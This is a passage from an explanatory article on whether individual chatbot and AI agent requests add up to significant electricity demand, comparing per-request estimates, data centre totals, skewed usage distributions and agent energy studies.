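# Do Small Individual Uses of AI Add Up to a Large Energy Demand?

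## The claim that small uses of AI add up

Many people who care about the climate wonder whether they should use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude less. A typical chatbot request uses about as much electricity as running a microwave oven for one second, according to Transformer's *We’re getting the argument about AI's environmental impact all wrong*. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure. Yet data centres, the buildings full of servers where AI models run, used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Germany generates about as much electricity in a year.

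People often argue that one AI request uses a trivial amount of energy, but users send billions of them, so the total is large and everyone should send fewer. The total follows from arithmetic, but the conclusion that everyone should send fewer requests is a judgement about what a person ought to do, and it can be wrong even if the total is correct.

### Units and terms

A watt measures how fast a device uses energy. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy that a one-watt device uses in an hour. A 1,000-watt microwave oven uses 1,000 Wh in an hour, or a little under 0.3 Wh in a second. Published figures for a typical AI request are close to that one-second amount.

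Household electricity use is measured in kilowatt-hours, and national use in terawatt-hours, a much larger unit. An average American household uses around 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research institute Epoch AI (Ostrovsky, 2026).

| Unit | Size | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Watt-hour (Wh) | One watt for one hour | A 10-watt light bulb for six minutes |
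| Kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1,000 Wh | The same bulb for 100 hours, or a microwave oven for one hour |
| Terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1 trillion Wh | Roughly 94,000 average American households for a year |

A *request* is one message that a user sends to an AI model, together with the model's answer. Many writers call it a prompt or a query. A *typical request* is a short text request near the middle of the range, such as a question about what to cook tonight.

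The 485 TWh covers everything that data centres run, including email, video streaming, online maps and banking as well as AI. Within that total, the IEA has a separate category, *AI-focused data centres*, for facilities built mainly to train and run AI models, and these account for the smaller part. Our World in Data notes that some AI work also runs in ordinary data centres. Still, 485 TWh overstates the energy use of AI, and overstates that of chatbots by more.

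AI models consume energy in two phases, training and inference. In *training*, thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text and adjust the model until it has learned the patterns in that text. Besides the final training run, companies also use a great deal of computing on experiments and on models they never release. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer requests. A language model writes its answer roughly a word at a time, and for each new word it processes the request and everything it has written so far, as Knowable Magazine explains in a guide to saving energy with chatbots. A long answer therefore uses more energy than a short one.

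The distinction between inference and training matters when estimating how much energy one use of AI takes. A request directly causes inference, but its link to training is less direct, because companies train models hoping to attract many users and would have trained the current ones without any particular user. Ostrovsky adds a share of the development energy to each request. This is a reasonable way to divide energy spent for all users, but one fewer request would not necessarily have saved that share.

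An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, making many model calls for one instruction. A user may type a single sentence asking a coding agent such as Claude Code to repair a program. The agent then reads files, drafts changes, runs tests and tries again, calling the model at every step. What looks like one use to the user is many in the data centre, with longer inputs and outputs than a chat usually has. The claim that each use takes little energy is therefore safe for typical requests, but separate evidence is needed for agents.

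### The argument, step by step

Set out as premises and conclusions, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Each use of AI costs little energy.
2. People make a very large number of uses.
3. The total is therefore large.
4. Each user should therefore use AI less.

One of the better short statements of the claim is a reader's comment on *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, an article in which the data scientist Hannah Ritchie tells people to stop feeling guilty about chatbots. The reader compared AI use to fast fashion. One shopper's cheap clothes account for some water and a few kilos of textile waste a year, which looks negligible in isolation, "but the thing is, I'm not the only one doing it." The reader also argued that each use shows companies that demand exists and they respond by doing more, a point that does not depend on adding up uses. *The true environmental cost of asking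 ChatGPT everything* (Pitcher, 2025) makes a similar argument. It grants that each action uses relatively little energy, but argues that this is no longer true once everyone uses ChatGPT for everything, and advises against using it for every question or mundane task.

The argument gets from its first two premises to its third by multiplication. Masley's *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad for the environment* gives the equation as total energy equals energy per prompt times the number of prompts. Nobody disputes the equation, but "little" times "very many" can be huge or trifling, depending on the two numbers. The argument can also go wrong by switching totals. The first two premises give the energy of the uses in question, such as personal chatbot requests, but at the third step people usually cite the electricity use of all data centres, which also includes video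 streaming, the training of models and the work that businesses hand to AI. Ritchie uses this distinction to reconcile the two opening facts, pointing out that individual chats are a relatively small part of what AI consumes.

The move from step three to step four is harder to defend, because no amount of energy implies a duty by itself. Andy Masley, whose essays on the subject have circulated widely, makes a comparison with candy bars. People around the world spend tens of billions of dollars on them, but a shopper can't tell from that total whether buying one is a waste of money. Another of his essays, *For the climate, little things don't add up*, opens with a parody in which the narrator plans to fight climate change by stopping the microwave one second early, reasoning that if everyone in the world did so, the savings would exceed all the energy the narrator will use in a lifetime.

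The parody is a good test because a typical AI request uses about as much energy as a second of microwave time. Its first three steps are the same as those in the argument about AI, and they are all true, but hardly anyone would accept its conclusion. The conclusion about AI must therefore rest on some further difference between AI and microwaves. AI use may be growing quickly while microwave use isn't. Some AI tasks may use far more energy than a second of microwave time. Many requests may have a substitute that works as well and uses less energy. User demand may also set off construction on a scale that no kitchen appliance does. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, calls this last point "the inevitable counter-argument", namely that the demand of all users together still drives the enormous investments. Each of these is a factual claim that could turn out true. The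 parody shows only that the four steps don't support the conclusion without at least one of them.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that AI use adds up can mean that the total is large in absolute terms, that it is a large share of all electricity use or emissions, or that each user has a reason to cut back. People often use evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

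Absolute size can be measured by estimating the energy used and comparing it with a quantity that people already regard as large, such as a country's consumption. Data centres as a whole are clearly large by this measure. Estimates for AI alone are rougher, and those for personal chatbot use are rougher still, because companies disclose little about how their computing is divided between purposes. Absolute size matters whatever the share of world consumption, because power stations and lines have to supply the electricity, and a new gas turbine affects the people who live beside it.

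A claim such as "AI is a tiny part of the problem" is incomplete unless the speaker specifies the problem, because AI's share can depend on the total it is measured against. The same number of terawatt-hours is a much smaller share of the world's energy than of its electricity, since energy also includes the petrol in cars and the gas in boilers. AI's share of carbon emissions also depends on how its electricity is generated. A request that runs on a coal-heavy grid causes more carbon emissions than an identical request on a grid supplied largely by nuclear and renewable power. A share that is small for the world can also be large for Ireland or Virginia, where data centres cluster.

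The claim that each user has a reason to cut back needs evidence about what would change if that person sent fewer requests. That depends partly on what the person would do instead. An ordinary web search would probably use less energy than the chatbot, and a drive to the library a good deal more. Masley argues that somebody who sits reading a chatbot's answers is likely using less energy than they otherwise would, because most other activities use more. The effect of cutting back also depends on how useful the requests were. Ritchie suggests that it might even do net harm, since people would lose the tool's benefits for a negligible saving. A defender of step four can reply that the reason doesn't depend on the effect of one request. Users might have reason to cut back to do their fair part in a joint effort, or to send a signal to companies. Those are respectable grounds, but they need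 an argument beyond a count of terawatt-hours.

Whether total energy use is large, whether one use is a significant share of it, and whether a person should forgo that use are separate questions. Hospitals together use a great deal of electricity, but that is not a reason for a patient to decline an X-ray. A lamp left on in an empty room accounts for a negligible share of electricity use, but there is still good reason to switch it off because it benefits nobody.

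### Who holds what

Sasha Luccioni, a computer scientist who led work on AI and climate at the AI company Hugging Face, is the best-known proponent of the view that casual uses matter. Luccioni told Pitcher that young people treat ChatGPT as a constant companion and ask it for the capital of a country when they could look it up, "and all of this adds up." In an interview for Masters of Scale's *The hidden environmental costs of a single AI prompt*, Luccioni advised using generative AI only when the task needs it, and said that users who collectively stopped "would make a big difference". This claim about collective action leaves open how much one person's restraint achieves. More recently, Luccioni has addressed companies as much as individuals. Goldman (2026), in *The AI boom sidelined sustainability. Two researchers want to change that*, reports that Luccioni has co-founded a group to advise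 organisations on their AI use and now thinks market demand may be the most effective way to bring about change.

Masley accepts the absolute claim and denies the other two. On this view, tiny things add up to a larger total but not a larger share of emissions, so a habit that makes up very little of one person's emissions will also make up very little of the world's. Masley also argues that campaigns against such habits distract from measures that would work.

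Transformer, a publication that covers AI and its politics, calls a single request "a rounding error" in a person's carbon footprint. It sees the serious question as the construction of data centres. Companies are building them on the assumption that use will grow almost exponentially, it says, and the damage will depend on where they are built and what powers them.

Ritchie, who also wrote the article for Our World in Data, concludes that AI's energy use is small for a person and for the world, but could strain the grids that have to supply it. In the earlier article, Ritchie says that AI's total demand is a problem, on a similar scale to other sectors that have to switch to electricity, such as cars and heating.

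These positions are closer than the tone of the debate suggests. None of their proponents thinks that one typical request does noticeable harm. Knowable Magazine repeats that "small things add up" and gives readers tips for leaner use, but it also says that AI text and images are probably a sliver of anyone's environmental footprint and that the main responsibility lies with technology companies. Ivana Drobnjak, a computer scientist at University College London, makes the modest claim there that individual choices "are not meaningless".

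Much of the remaining disagreement comes from what each side compares a request with. Luccioni and Günter Klambauer, an AI researcher at Johannes Kepler University in Austria, compare it with a tool that uses less energy for the same job. Klambauer told Knowable Magazine that asking ChatGPT about the weather is like taking a Concorde to the supermarket. Masley and Ritchie compare a request with everything else a person does in a day, from heating to driving. Both comparisons can be accurate, since looking up capital cities in an encyclopedia instead of asking a chatbot may greatly reduce the energy used for that task but barely change a person's total for the day.

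## From one request to a yearly total

Researchers estimate the energy of one request by measuring or modelling the machines that answer it. They estimate the energy use of whole data centres from the equipment installed there and what it consumes. Multiplying the energy of one ChatGPT request by the number of requests gives well under 1% of the energy that AI-focused data centres use.

### What the published figures count

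Google has published the most detail. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text request to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. They metered the machines that run Gemini, added up the energy over a day or longer and divided it by the number of requests. Of the 0.24 Wh, the AI chips used 0.14 Wh, the ordinary processors and memory that support them used 0.06 Wh, machines kept idle in case of a surge or breakdown used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and power conversion used 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes model training, data storage, the user's phone or laptop, and the outside network that carries the request to Google.

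The estimate depends a good deal on what it includes. When the same team counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. They also found that two earlier benchmarks of Meta's openly available Llama 3.1 model differed by a factor of six because the testers had made different assumptions.

Google's figure is a median, or middle value, so multiplying it by the number of requests does not give the total energy used. That calculation requires the mean, which is the total divided by the number of requests. Google calculated the mean energy per request for each model behind the Gemini app, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and reported the mean for the model that served the middle request. It avoided an overall mean because a small share of requests uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which would make the result unrepresentative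 of a typical user.

In *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*, the climate and energy writer Ketan Joshi objects that Google published no mean, no range and no total for the whole system. It also published nothing on images or video, although it could evidently have measured them in the same way. The objection is sound for anyone who wants a total, but it doesn't show that 0.24 Wh is wrong for an ordinary text question. Joshi also complains that Google never said in which direction its data are skewed. The team's explanation more or less answers that, because if a few requests use far more energy than the rest, the mean is above the median, though only Google knows by how much.

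OpenAI has published less. In a June 2025 blog post quoted by Willison (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours". If Altman meant the mean over all ChatGPT requests, this figure is suitable for calculating a total. But he didn't say whether it covers images, long reasoning, idle machines or cooling, and Elsworth and colleagues conclude that nobody can compare it with other estimates. In *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, David Mytton welcomed an official number but found much missing from it. The French company Mistral also published an assessment in 2025, but it reported the carbon emissions and water use of a typical answer instead of its energy use.

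Epoch AI reached a similar figure, 0.3 Wh, without any data from inside OpenAI. Its estimate from early 2025 is for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and goes as follows:

1. A language model writes in *tokens*, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of a word. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every *active parameter*, meaning every one of the model's internal numbers that it uses for that token.
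2. Epoch assumed 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens, which makes 100 trillion operations.
3. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, could do that in a tenth of a second at top speed. Chips that serve chatbots probably reach about a tenth of top speed, so the answer takes one second of a chip's time.
4. With its share of the server and the cooling, the chip draws about 1,050 watts. Over one second that comes to about 0.3 Wh.

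Several of these inputs are guesses, and Epoch says other reasonable choices could give anything from 0.1 to 4 Wh. The researcher Alex de Vries's much-repeated 2023 estimate of 3 Wh assumed answers four times as long, much longer inputs and less efficient chips. The agreement between Epoch's estimate and the two companies' figures is good evidence that a typical request in 2025 used a few tenths of a watt-hour, but it isn't precise enough to show whether the right figure was 0.2 or 0.5.

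Newer figures come mostly from outside the companies. In July 2026, Ostrovsky gave a figure of 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, including its share of the energy used in development. In September 2026, Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* reported that no AI company had published how its models compare in energy use. The article covers the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which tries to fill that gap. The group's researchers measure open models on known hardware, match each closed model to the open ones that perform most like it, and estimate its energy use from theirs. They found that large models such as Anthropic's Opus use nearly four times as much energy on average as the same companies' small ones. By default, they assume that cooling and other overheads add 45% to the computing energy, an average for American data centres. Google reports 9%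 for its own data centres, so the same request may well use more energy in another company's.

### Multiplying by the number of requests

According to Knowable Magazine, Ivana Drobnjak estimated from OpenAI's 2025 numbers that ChatGPT receives around 3.2 billion requests a day. That is about 1.17 trillion a year, so each watt-hour per request adds about 1.17 TWh to the yearly total.

| Energy per request | Origin of the figure | Total for ChatGPT in a year |
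|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh | Elsworth and colleagues, median Gemini text request | 0.28 TWh |
| 0.3 Wh | Epoch AI, typical GPT-4o request | 0.35 TWh |
| 0.34 Wh | Altman, "average" ChatGPT request | 0.40 TWh |
| 0.6 Wh | Ostrovsky, free chatbot with a share of development | 0.70 TWh |
| 3 Wh | De Vries, 2023 estimate for ChatGPT | 3.5 TWh |

Altman's figure is the most suitable here because it is for ChatGPT itself and he at least claims it is an average. By that figure, ChatGPT would use 0.4 TWh a year, about as much electricity as 37,000 average American households. If other chatbots together handled four times as many requests as ChatGPT, the total for all chatbots would be about 2 TWh a year.

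The IEA estimates that if simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search in the world, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres consume. At 0.3 Wh each, simple text requests could reach about 36 billion a day, 11 times Drobnjak's figure for ChatGPT, before they used 4 TWh a year.

### The totals for data centres

The IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 is made up of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres and 330 TWh for all other data centres. It includes cooling and lighting but not the devices people use to read the answers. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17% that year, and use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. The 17% growth rate implies a total of about 415 TWh for 2024, so the 414 TWh that Knowable Magazine presents as current consumption seems to be the 2024 figure.

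Some reports give a much higher total. The Energy Institute's yearly review of world energy uses an estimate of 788 TWh for 2025 from S&P Global, a data company. Our World in Data compared this estimate with the IEA's and found that the main known difference is that S&P includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, and the IEA doesn't. That explains between half and two-thirds of the gap. The rest probably comes from their methods. S&P starts from the capacity of existing data centres and assumes how heavily operators use it, whereas the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. Neither organisation explains its method in enough detail for outsiders to be sure.

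Even without cryptocurrency, two serious estimates of the same thing differ by 100 to 150 TWh, nearly as much as the IEA's whole figure of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres. That figure is also uncertain because the IEA classifies whole buildings rather than individual computing jobs. As a rough check, 155 TWh spread over a year is a constant draw of about 18 gigawatts (18 billion watts). Ostrovsky puts the power use of AI computing in mid-2026 at "tens of gigawatts", which is about what one would expect after another half-year or so of rapid growth.

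The 155 TWh is almost 400 times the 0.4 TWh for ChatGPT's requests. In October 2025, Altman said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Dividing 155 TWh among 800 million people gives about 530 Wh each per day, or about 1,800 typical requests. Drobnjak's estimate amounts to about four requests a day per user. The division is only an illustration and doesn't give a chatbot user's footprint, since AI has many other users and many uses besides chat.

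An error in the energy per request can't explain a gap this wide. Even if the true average were ten times Altman's figure, ChatGPT would use 4 TWh a year, which is under 3% of the AI-focused total.

### Where the rest of the electricity goes

Much of OpenAI's electricity goes to uses other than short chats. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it rents had a power capacity of 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. At full power for a year, the smaller capacity would use about 5 TWh and the larger about 17 TWh. OpenAI's actual use in 2025 probably fell between the two, and even 5 TWh is more than ten times the yearly total for ChatGPT's requests.

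Heavier requests account for some of the difference. According to the IEA, making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Businesses that build OpenAI's models into their own software account for some more, but research and development accounts for a large part.

The best evidence on how much AI computing goes to answering requests is financial. Epoch AI used press reports of documents that OpenAI showed to investors to estimate the company's spending on computing in 2024. It estimated about $5 billion for research and training and $1.8 billion for inference, or answering requests, which is only about a quarter of the combined amount. The inference figure leaves out Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models on its own account for products such as Copilot. Epoch thinks Microsoft may have spent less on this than OpenAI did.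 Even if the two had spent the same amount, research and training would have taken more than half of the total.

Spending doesn't track electricity use exactly, though, because an hour of a rented chip costs the same whether the chip is busy or idle, and an idle chip draws less power. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that chips tend to sit idle more during research than during a final training run, because experiments fail and researchers stop to fix them. Spending may therefore overstate research's share of electricity use, but nobody has published figures that would show by how much.

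Most published estimates of the energy to train a model cover only the *final training run*, which produces the model a company releases. Denain and Wu also estimate that this run took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing. The figure was about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The sample is small and the estimates have wide margins, but the final run was a minority of the cost at all three companies.

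This evidence conflicts with a common view that inference dominates AI's energy use. Our World in Data supports that view with Epoch's estimate that training Grok 4, a large model from Elon Musk's company xAI, used 0.31 TWh. That is 0.2% of the 155 TWh, but about three-quarters of the sum for a year of ChatGPT requests. The estimate can't show that inference dominates, because it covers only one final run at one company and leaves out most of what companies spend on development. If xAI's research followed the pattern that Denain and Wu found, and its electricity use was proportional to spending, the work behind Grok 4 would have used something like 1.4 to 3 TWh.

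The balance may be moving towards inference. Epoch AI reports a projection that OpenAI's spending on research computing would rise to about $9 billion in 2025, and media reports put its total computing bill that year at $16 billion. Together, these figures suggest that research and training took a little over half of the bill, down from about three-quarters the year before. The size of the shift is uncertain because the two figures come from different reports and one is a forecast. *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an older theoretical analysis from Epoch AI, argues that companies should spend comparable amounts on training and inference if more of one can make up for less of the other without making their models worse.

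Epoch estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. The rest serves smaller AI companies, firms that rent chips for their own purposes, and systems that generate images and sound, control robots or model biological molecules.

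Advertising and recommendation are among the largest of these other uses. The systems that choose which posts and advertisements appear in an Instagram feed are also large AI models, built on the same basic design as chatbots. Meta, Instagram's owner, had roughly a tenth of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and outside analysts thought that about half of Meta's computing went to recommendations in mid-2025. If electricity use was proportional to computing power, recommendations would have used about 8 TWh, some 20 times the total for ChatGPT's requests. The estimate is crude because older chips use more electricity for the same work and Meta later moved computing towards its AI laboratory. Still, someone who has never used a chatbot may cause a fair amount of AI computing by scrolling through a feed.

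Business customers matter on a similar scale. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing and says about half of that goes to its cloud division, which rents computing to other firms and runs Gemini for corporate clients. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) warns that the estimates for the Google and Meta laboratories are especially uncertain because outsiders must infer how each parent company divides its chips.

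Two other candidates account for less energy than they might seem to. The first is text generated without anyone clearly asking for it, as when Google puts an AI answer above its search results. Joshi suspects this is a big share of all text generation, which may be true of the number of answers. But by the IEA's calculation, even answering every web search in the world with AI would use less than 4 TWh, as long as the answers were simple. The second is idle capacity, which already makes up about a tenth of Google's 0.24 Wh. Other operators may keep more machines idle, but that could raise the energy of a request only by some fraction, not by a factor of hundreds.

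Inference may therefore dominate worldwide even if it doesn't at OpenAI. If all five of the largest developers divided their computing as OpenAI seems to have done in 2024 and 2025, their research and training would take at most a quarter to three-eighths of the world's AI computing. Much of the rest is inference, such as recommending posts or running models for business customers. But smaller companies also train models, and nobody knows how much of the rented computing goes to training. Our World in Data may well be right that inference uses more than training worldwide, but most of that inference isn't people typing short questions into a chatbot.

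## Heavy requests, AI agents and heavy users

The published figures of 0.24 to 0.34 Wh mostly describe a typical request. Total energy use depends on the mean per request, which a few very heavy requests can raise far above the typical figure.

Suppose a chatbot answers ten requests that use 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 4.6 Wh. Together they use 8 Wh, so the mean is 0.8 Wh, while the median is 0.3 Wh. Multiplying the median by ten gives 3 Wh, less than half the actual total. If the heaviest request used twice as much, the total would rise to 12.6 Wh, but the median would stay at 0.3 Wh. Halving the heaviest request would save 2.3 Wh, almost as much as cancelling the eight lightest. Natural gas leaks are similarly uneven, with a few very large ones releasing much of the gas.

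AI requests vary in energy use mainly because some make the model process much more text than others. A *reasoning model* works through a problem in writing before it answers, and the user often sees little of that text. In an example from *Where Should Agents Live?* (2026), the reasoning version of Microsoft's Phi-4 wrote 6,780 tokens on a task that took the standard version 378.

### A model of AI use at a university

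Outsiders can't measure the mean for commercial chatbots, but they can model it. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, did so for Australian universities. Their model works out the energy of a request as follows:

1. It draws an input length and an answer length, in tokens, for one of six kinds of request. Most lengths are modest and a few are very long.
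2. It calculates how long the chips need for each token. They read many input tokens at once but write the answer one token at a time, so reading and writing run at different speeds. Both speeds depend on the size of the model and on how fast the chips calculate and fetch data from memory. A server handles many requests together, and each request counts only for its share of the time.
3. It multiplies that time by the power the servers draw, which the researchers set at 70% of the maximum.
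4. It adds cooling and other building overheads, then another 31% for networking, spare machines and uneven demand over the day.

As an equation, this is

E = P × (T_in × t_in + T_out × t_out) ÷ 3,600 × PUE × 1.31

where E is the energy in watt-hours, P is the power in watts, T_in and T_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and t_in and t_out are the seconds per token. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the electricity used by the whole building divided by the electricity used by its computers.

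The researchers ran the calculation for four hypothetical models patterned on large open ones, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. The median request used 0.297 Wh and the mean was 0.797 Wh, 2.7 times the median. The heaviest 10% of requests used 57.8% of the electricity, and the heaviest 1% used 22.6%.

| Kind of request | Median (Wh) | Mean (Wh) | 95% of requests use less than (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
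| General chat | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Long document | 0.17 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| Code completion | 0.21 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.85 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Deep problem solving | 2.4 | 5.5 | 20 |
| All requests | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.8 |

Even within each kind of request, mean energy use is well above the median. Garland and Heneghan apply this to a Washington Post column that likened asking a chatbot 100 questions to heating a burrito. At the median, 100 requests use about 30 Wh, enough to run a 1,000-watt microwave oven for a little under two minutes. At the mean, they use about 80 Wh, enough for nearly five minutes. The column's comparison was too low by a factor of 2.7, though running a microwave for five minutes still doesn't use much electricity.

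The model's speed calculation is its best-tested part. The researchers compared it with 19 published measurements of open models on Nvidia chips. They used six of the measurements to set one parameter, and the predictions for 12 of the other 13 were within a factor of two.

The overall median, the overall mean and the 57.8% all depend on an assumed mix of requests, which the researchers call illustrative. The model's median of 0.297 Wh is close to the companies' figures, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears, because general chat alone has a median of 0.14 Wh and a mix with more chat would have given a lower number. The 57.8% also pools results from all four hypothetical models, so some of the spread comes from not knowing what the commercial models are like. Google chose not to publish an overall mean because a small share of requests would dominate it, which is independent evidence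 that the distribution is skewed, though the factor of 2.7 is much less certain.

### From the median to a university's total

Garland and Heneghan then estimated a year of AI use at a university with 20,000 students. In their scenario for present use, students and staff send 17.2 million messages a year. Some messages start agents that call the model again, which brings the number of model calls to 19.4 million. These calls use an estimated 17.3 MWh (megawatt-hours, or thousands of kWh) of electricity, with a range of 3.1 to 47.1 MWh.

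Someone who multiplied the 17.2 million visible messages by the median would get 5.1 MWh, too low by a factor of 3.4. In a scenario for 2030 with much heavier use of agents, the same shortcut gives 19 MWh when the model's total is 287 MWh, an error of 15 times. Dividing the paper's totals step by step separates three causes:

| Reason the shortcut is too low | Present use | 2030 scenario |
|---|---|---|
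| The mean is higher than the median | 2.68 times | 2.68 times |
| Agents make calls that users don't see | 1.13 times | 2.17 times |
| The university's calls are heavier than the model's average request | 1.12 times | 2.57 times |
| All three multiplied together | 3.4 times | 15 times |

Today, the skew accounts for most of the error. In the 2030 scenario, AI agents and the long texts they process matter more, and agents use about 78% of the electricity.

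The paper also states that scaling up a median can be wrong by a factor of two to six, which seems to contradict the 3.4 and the 15. The main text doesn't derive that range, but its nearest calculation multiplies the median by the number of model calls, including those that agents make, instead of by the number of visible messages. The result accounts for 33% of the electricity under present use, 24% in a middle scenario where the university actively supports AI, and 14.5% in the 2030 scenario, so the estimates are too low by factors of about three, four and seven. The "two to six" is probably a loose summary of this comparison. Few users or universities could do this calculation, because they can count their messages but usually not the calls behind them.

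More of the inputs are assumptions at this stage. The researchers had some evidence on how often people send messages, including averages of 26 a week for ChatGPT users overall and 34 a week at Virginia Tech. They had no university data on how often messages start agents or how many calls those agents make. They describe the 2030 scenario as a stress test, and they calculated its 287 MWh by assuming that a given request will take as much energy to serve as it does now.

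Even after the correction, the amounts are small. The 17.3 MWh is less than two average American households use in a year, or under 1 kWh per student. The 287 MWh would supply about 27 such households for a year.

Multiplying by 3.4 would also raise the yearly total for ChatGPT's requests from 0.28 TWh, at Google's median, to about 1 TWh, which is still under 1% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

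### How much energy agents use

Agents can use far more energy than a chat because they process so much text. Each time an agent opens a file or runs a command, the model rereads the instructions, the files and the results of earlier steps before choosing the next step. Data centres keep a *cache*, a stored copy of the calculations for text the model has already processed, so rereading takes much less computation. But a long task can involve hundreds of steps, and the text grows with each one.

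The most detailed account of one person's use is *The real energy use of agentic AI*, an August 2026 post on The Climate Brink by Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe. Hausfather examined eight weeks of logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In that time, 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. A simple chat exchange uses about a thousand tokens.

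Hausfather estimates that this took about 170 kWh, or 150 Wh per prompt and an average of 3.0 kWh a day. The token counts are exact, but Anthropic publishes no energy figures, so Hausfather converted tokens to electricity using three published methods. Together they gave a range of 70 to 330 kWh, or an average of 1.2 to 5.9 kWh a day. The heaviest day, when several agents worked in parallel on a large analysis of geographical data, took about 11 kWh, more than a third of what an American household uses in a day.

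About 96% of the tokens were text the agent reread from the cache, and only 0.4% were text the model wrote. Hausfather assumes that a cached token needs a tenth of the energy of a new one, so rereading takes a smaller share of the electricity than of the tokens. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, made similar estimates of energy per token, starting from Epoch AI's work on chatbots: 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million cached tokens. These figures give a total of about 190 kWh for Hausfather's logs, of which rereading takes about 120 kWh, or a little over 60%.

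Couch also uses Claude Code, but less heavily. According to Hunner (2026), Couch's use came to about 1,300 Wh a day, or 3.7% of the electricity generated per person in the US. Couch's median session used 41 Wh, compared with about 600 Wh for Hausfather's. Hausfather's sessions were much longer, with more than a hundred model calls to Couch's 24, and often included extra agents working on large data sets.

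Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates of the energy of AI tasks and adjusted them, as far as possible, to count the same equipment. The central values and ranges for heavier uses are as follows:

| Task | Central value (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Chat about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
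| One short video | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task given to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 |

The agent figures are less solid than they look in a table. They come from the logs of two people, Couch and Hausfather, and the 150 Wh figure comes from Hausfather's logs alone. The video figures come from open models because no company has published measurements for its own video generators. Even the value for reasoning answers relies almost entirely on one modelling study and is three times Garland and Heneghan's mean of 1.6 Wh.

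Many agents do much less work than these. *Where Should Agents Live?* cites findings that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a group of agents about 15 times as many. It also cites research in which 15 times as many tokens took 13 times as much energy. If those ratios hold for an ordinary chatbot request of 0.34 Wh, a simple agent task would use between 1 and 5 Wh. Hausfather quotes a much higher estimate from a report by Watershed, a carbon accounting company, of 50 to 500 Wh for an agent task with 5 to 50 calls to a leading model. A single energy figure for "an AI agent" therefore means little without a description of the task.

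The Sustainable AI Group has tried to make agents comparable by applying the method of its CLEER Dashboard to recorded coding sessions. The September 2026 version offers light, typical and heavy sessions and assigns every model the same number of tokens. It is therefore useful for choosing an efficient model, but it doesn't measure how many tokens people's agents use. Judging by the logs, token use seems to matter more than the choice of model.

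### The estimate of 200 gigawatts

In July 2026, South Korean newspapers reported that AI agents use 136 times as much electricity as a chatbot. The number comes from *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning* (2025), a study by Minsoo Rhu's group at KAIST, a South Korean university. The group calculated that if such agents handled as many queries as Google Search, they would need 199 gigawatts, over 40% of the average load on the American grid.

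The researchers tested two agent designs, Reflexion and LATS, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Reflexion attempts an answer, reviews its mistakes and tries again, while LATS explores several lines of reasoning at once. They ran each design on the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, using the settings that gave the most correct answers.

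| Model and agent design | Correct answers | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, Reflexion | 67% | 348 Wh |
| Large model, LATS | 82% | 158 Wh |
| Small model, Reflexion | 38% | 42 Wh |
| Small model, LATS | 80% | 23 Wh |

The figure of 136 is 348 Wh divided by the 2.55 Wh that the large model used for an ordinary chatbot answer. In its announcement, KAIST calls 348 Wh the average for an agent using a model of that size, but LATS used less than half as much energy with the same model and got more answers right. LATS with the small model also got more answers right than the combination that used 348 Wh, using a fifteenth of the energy.

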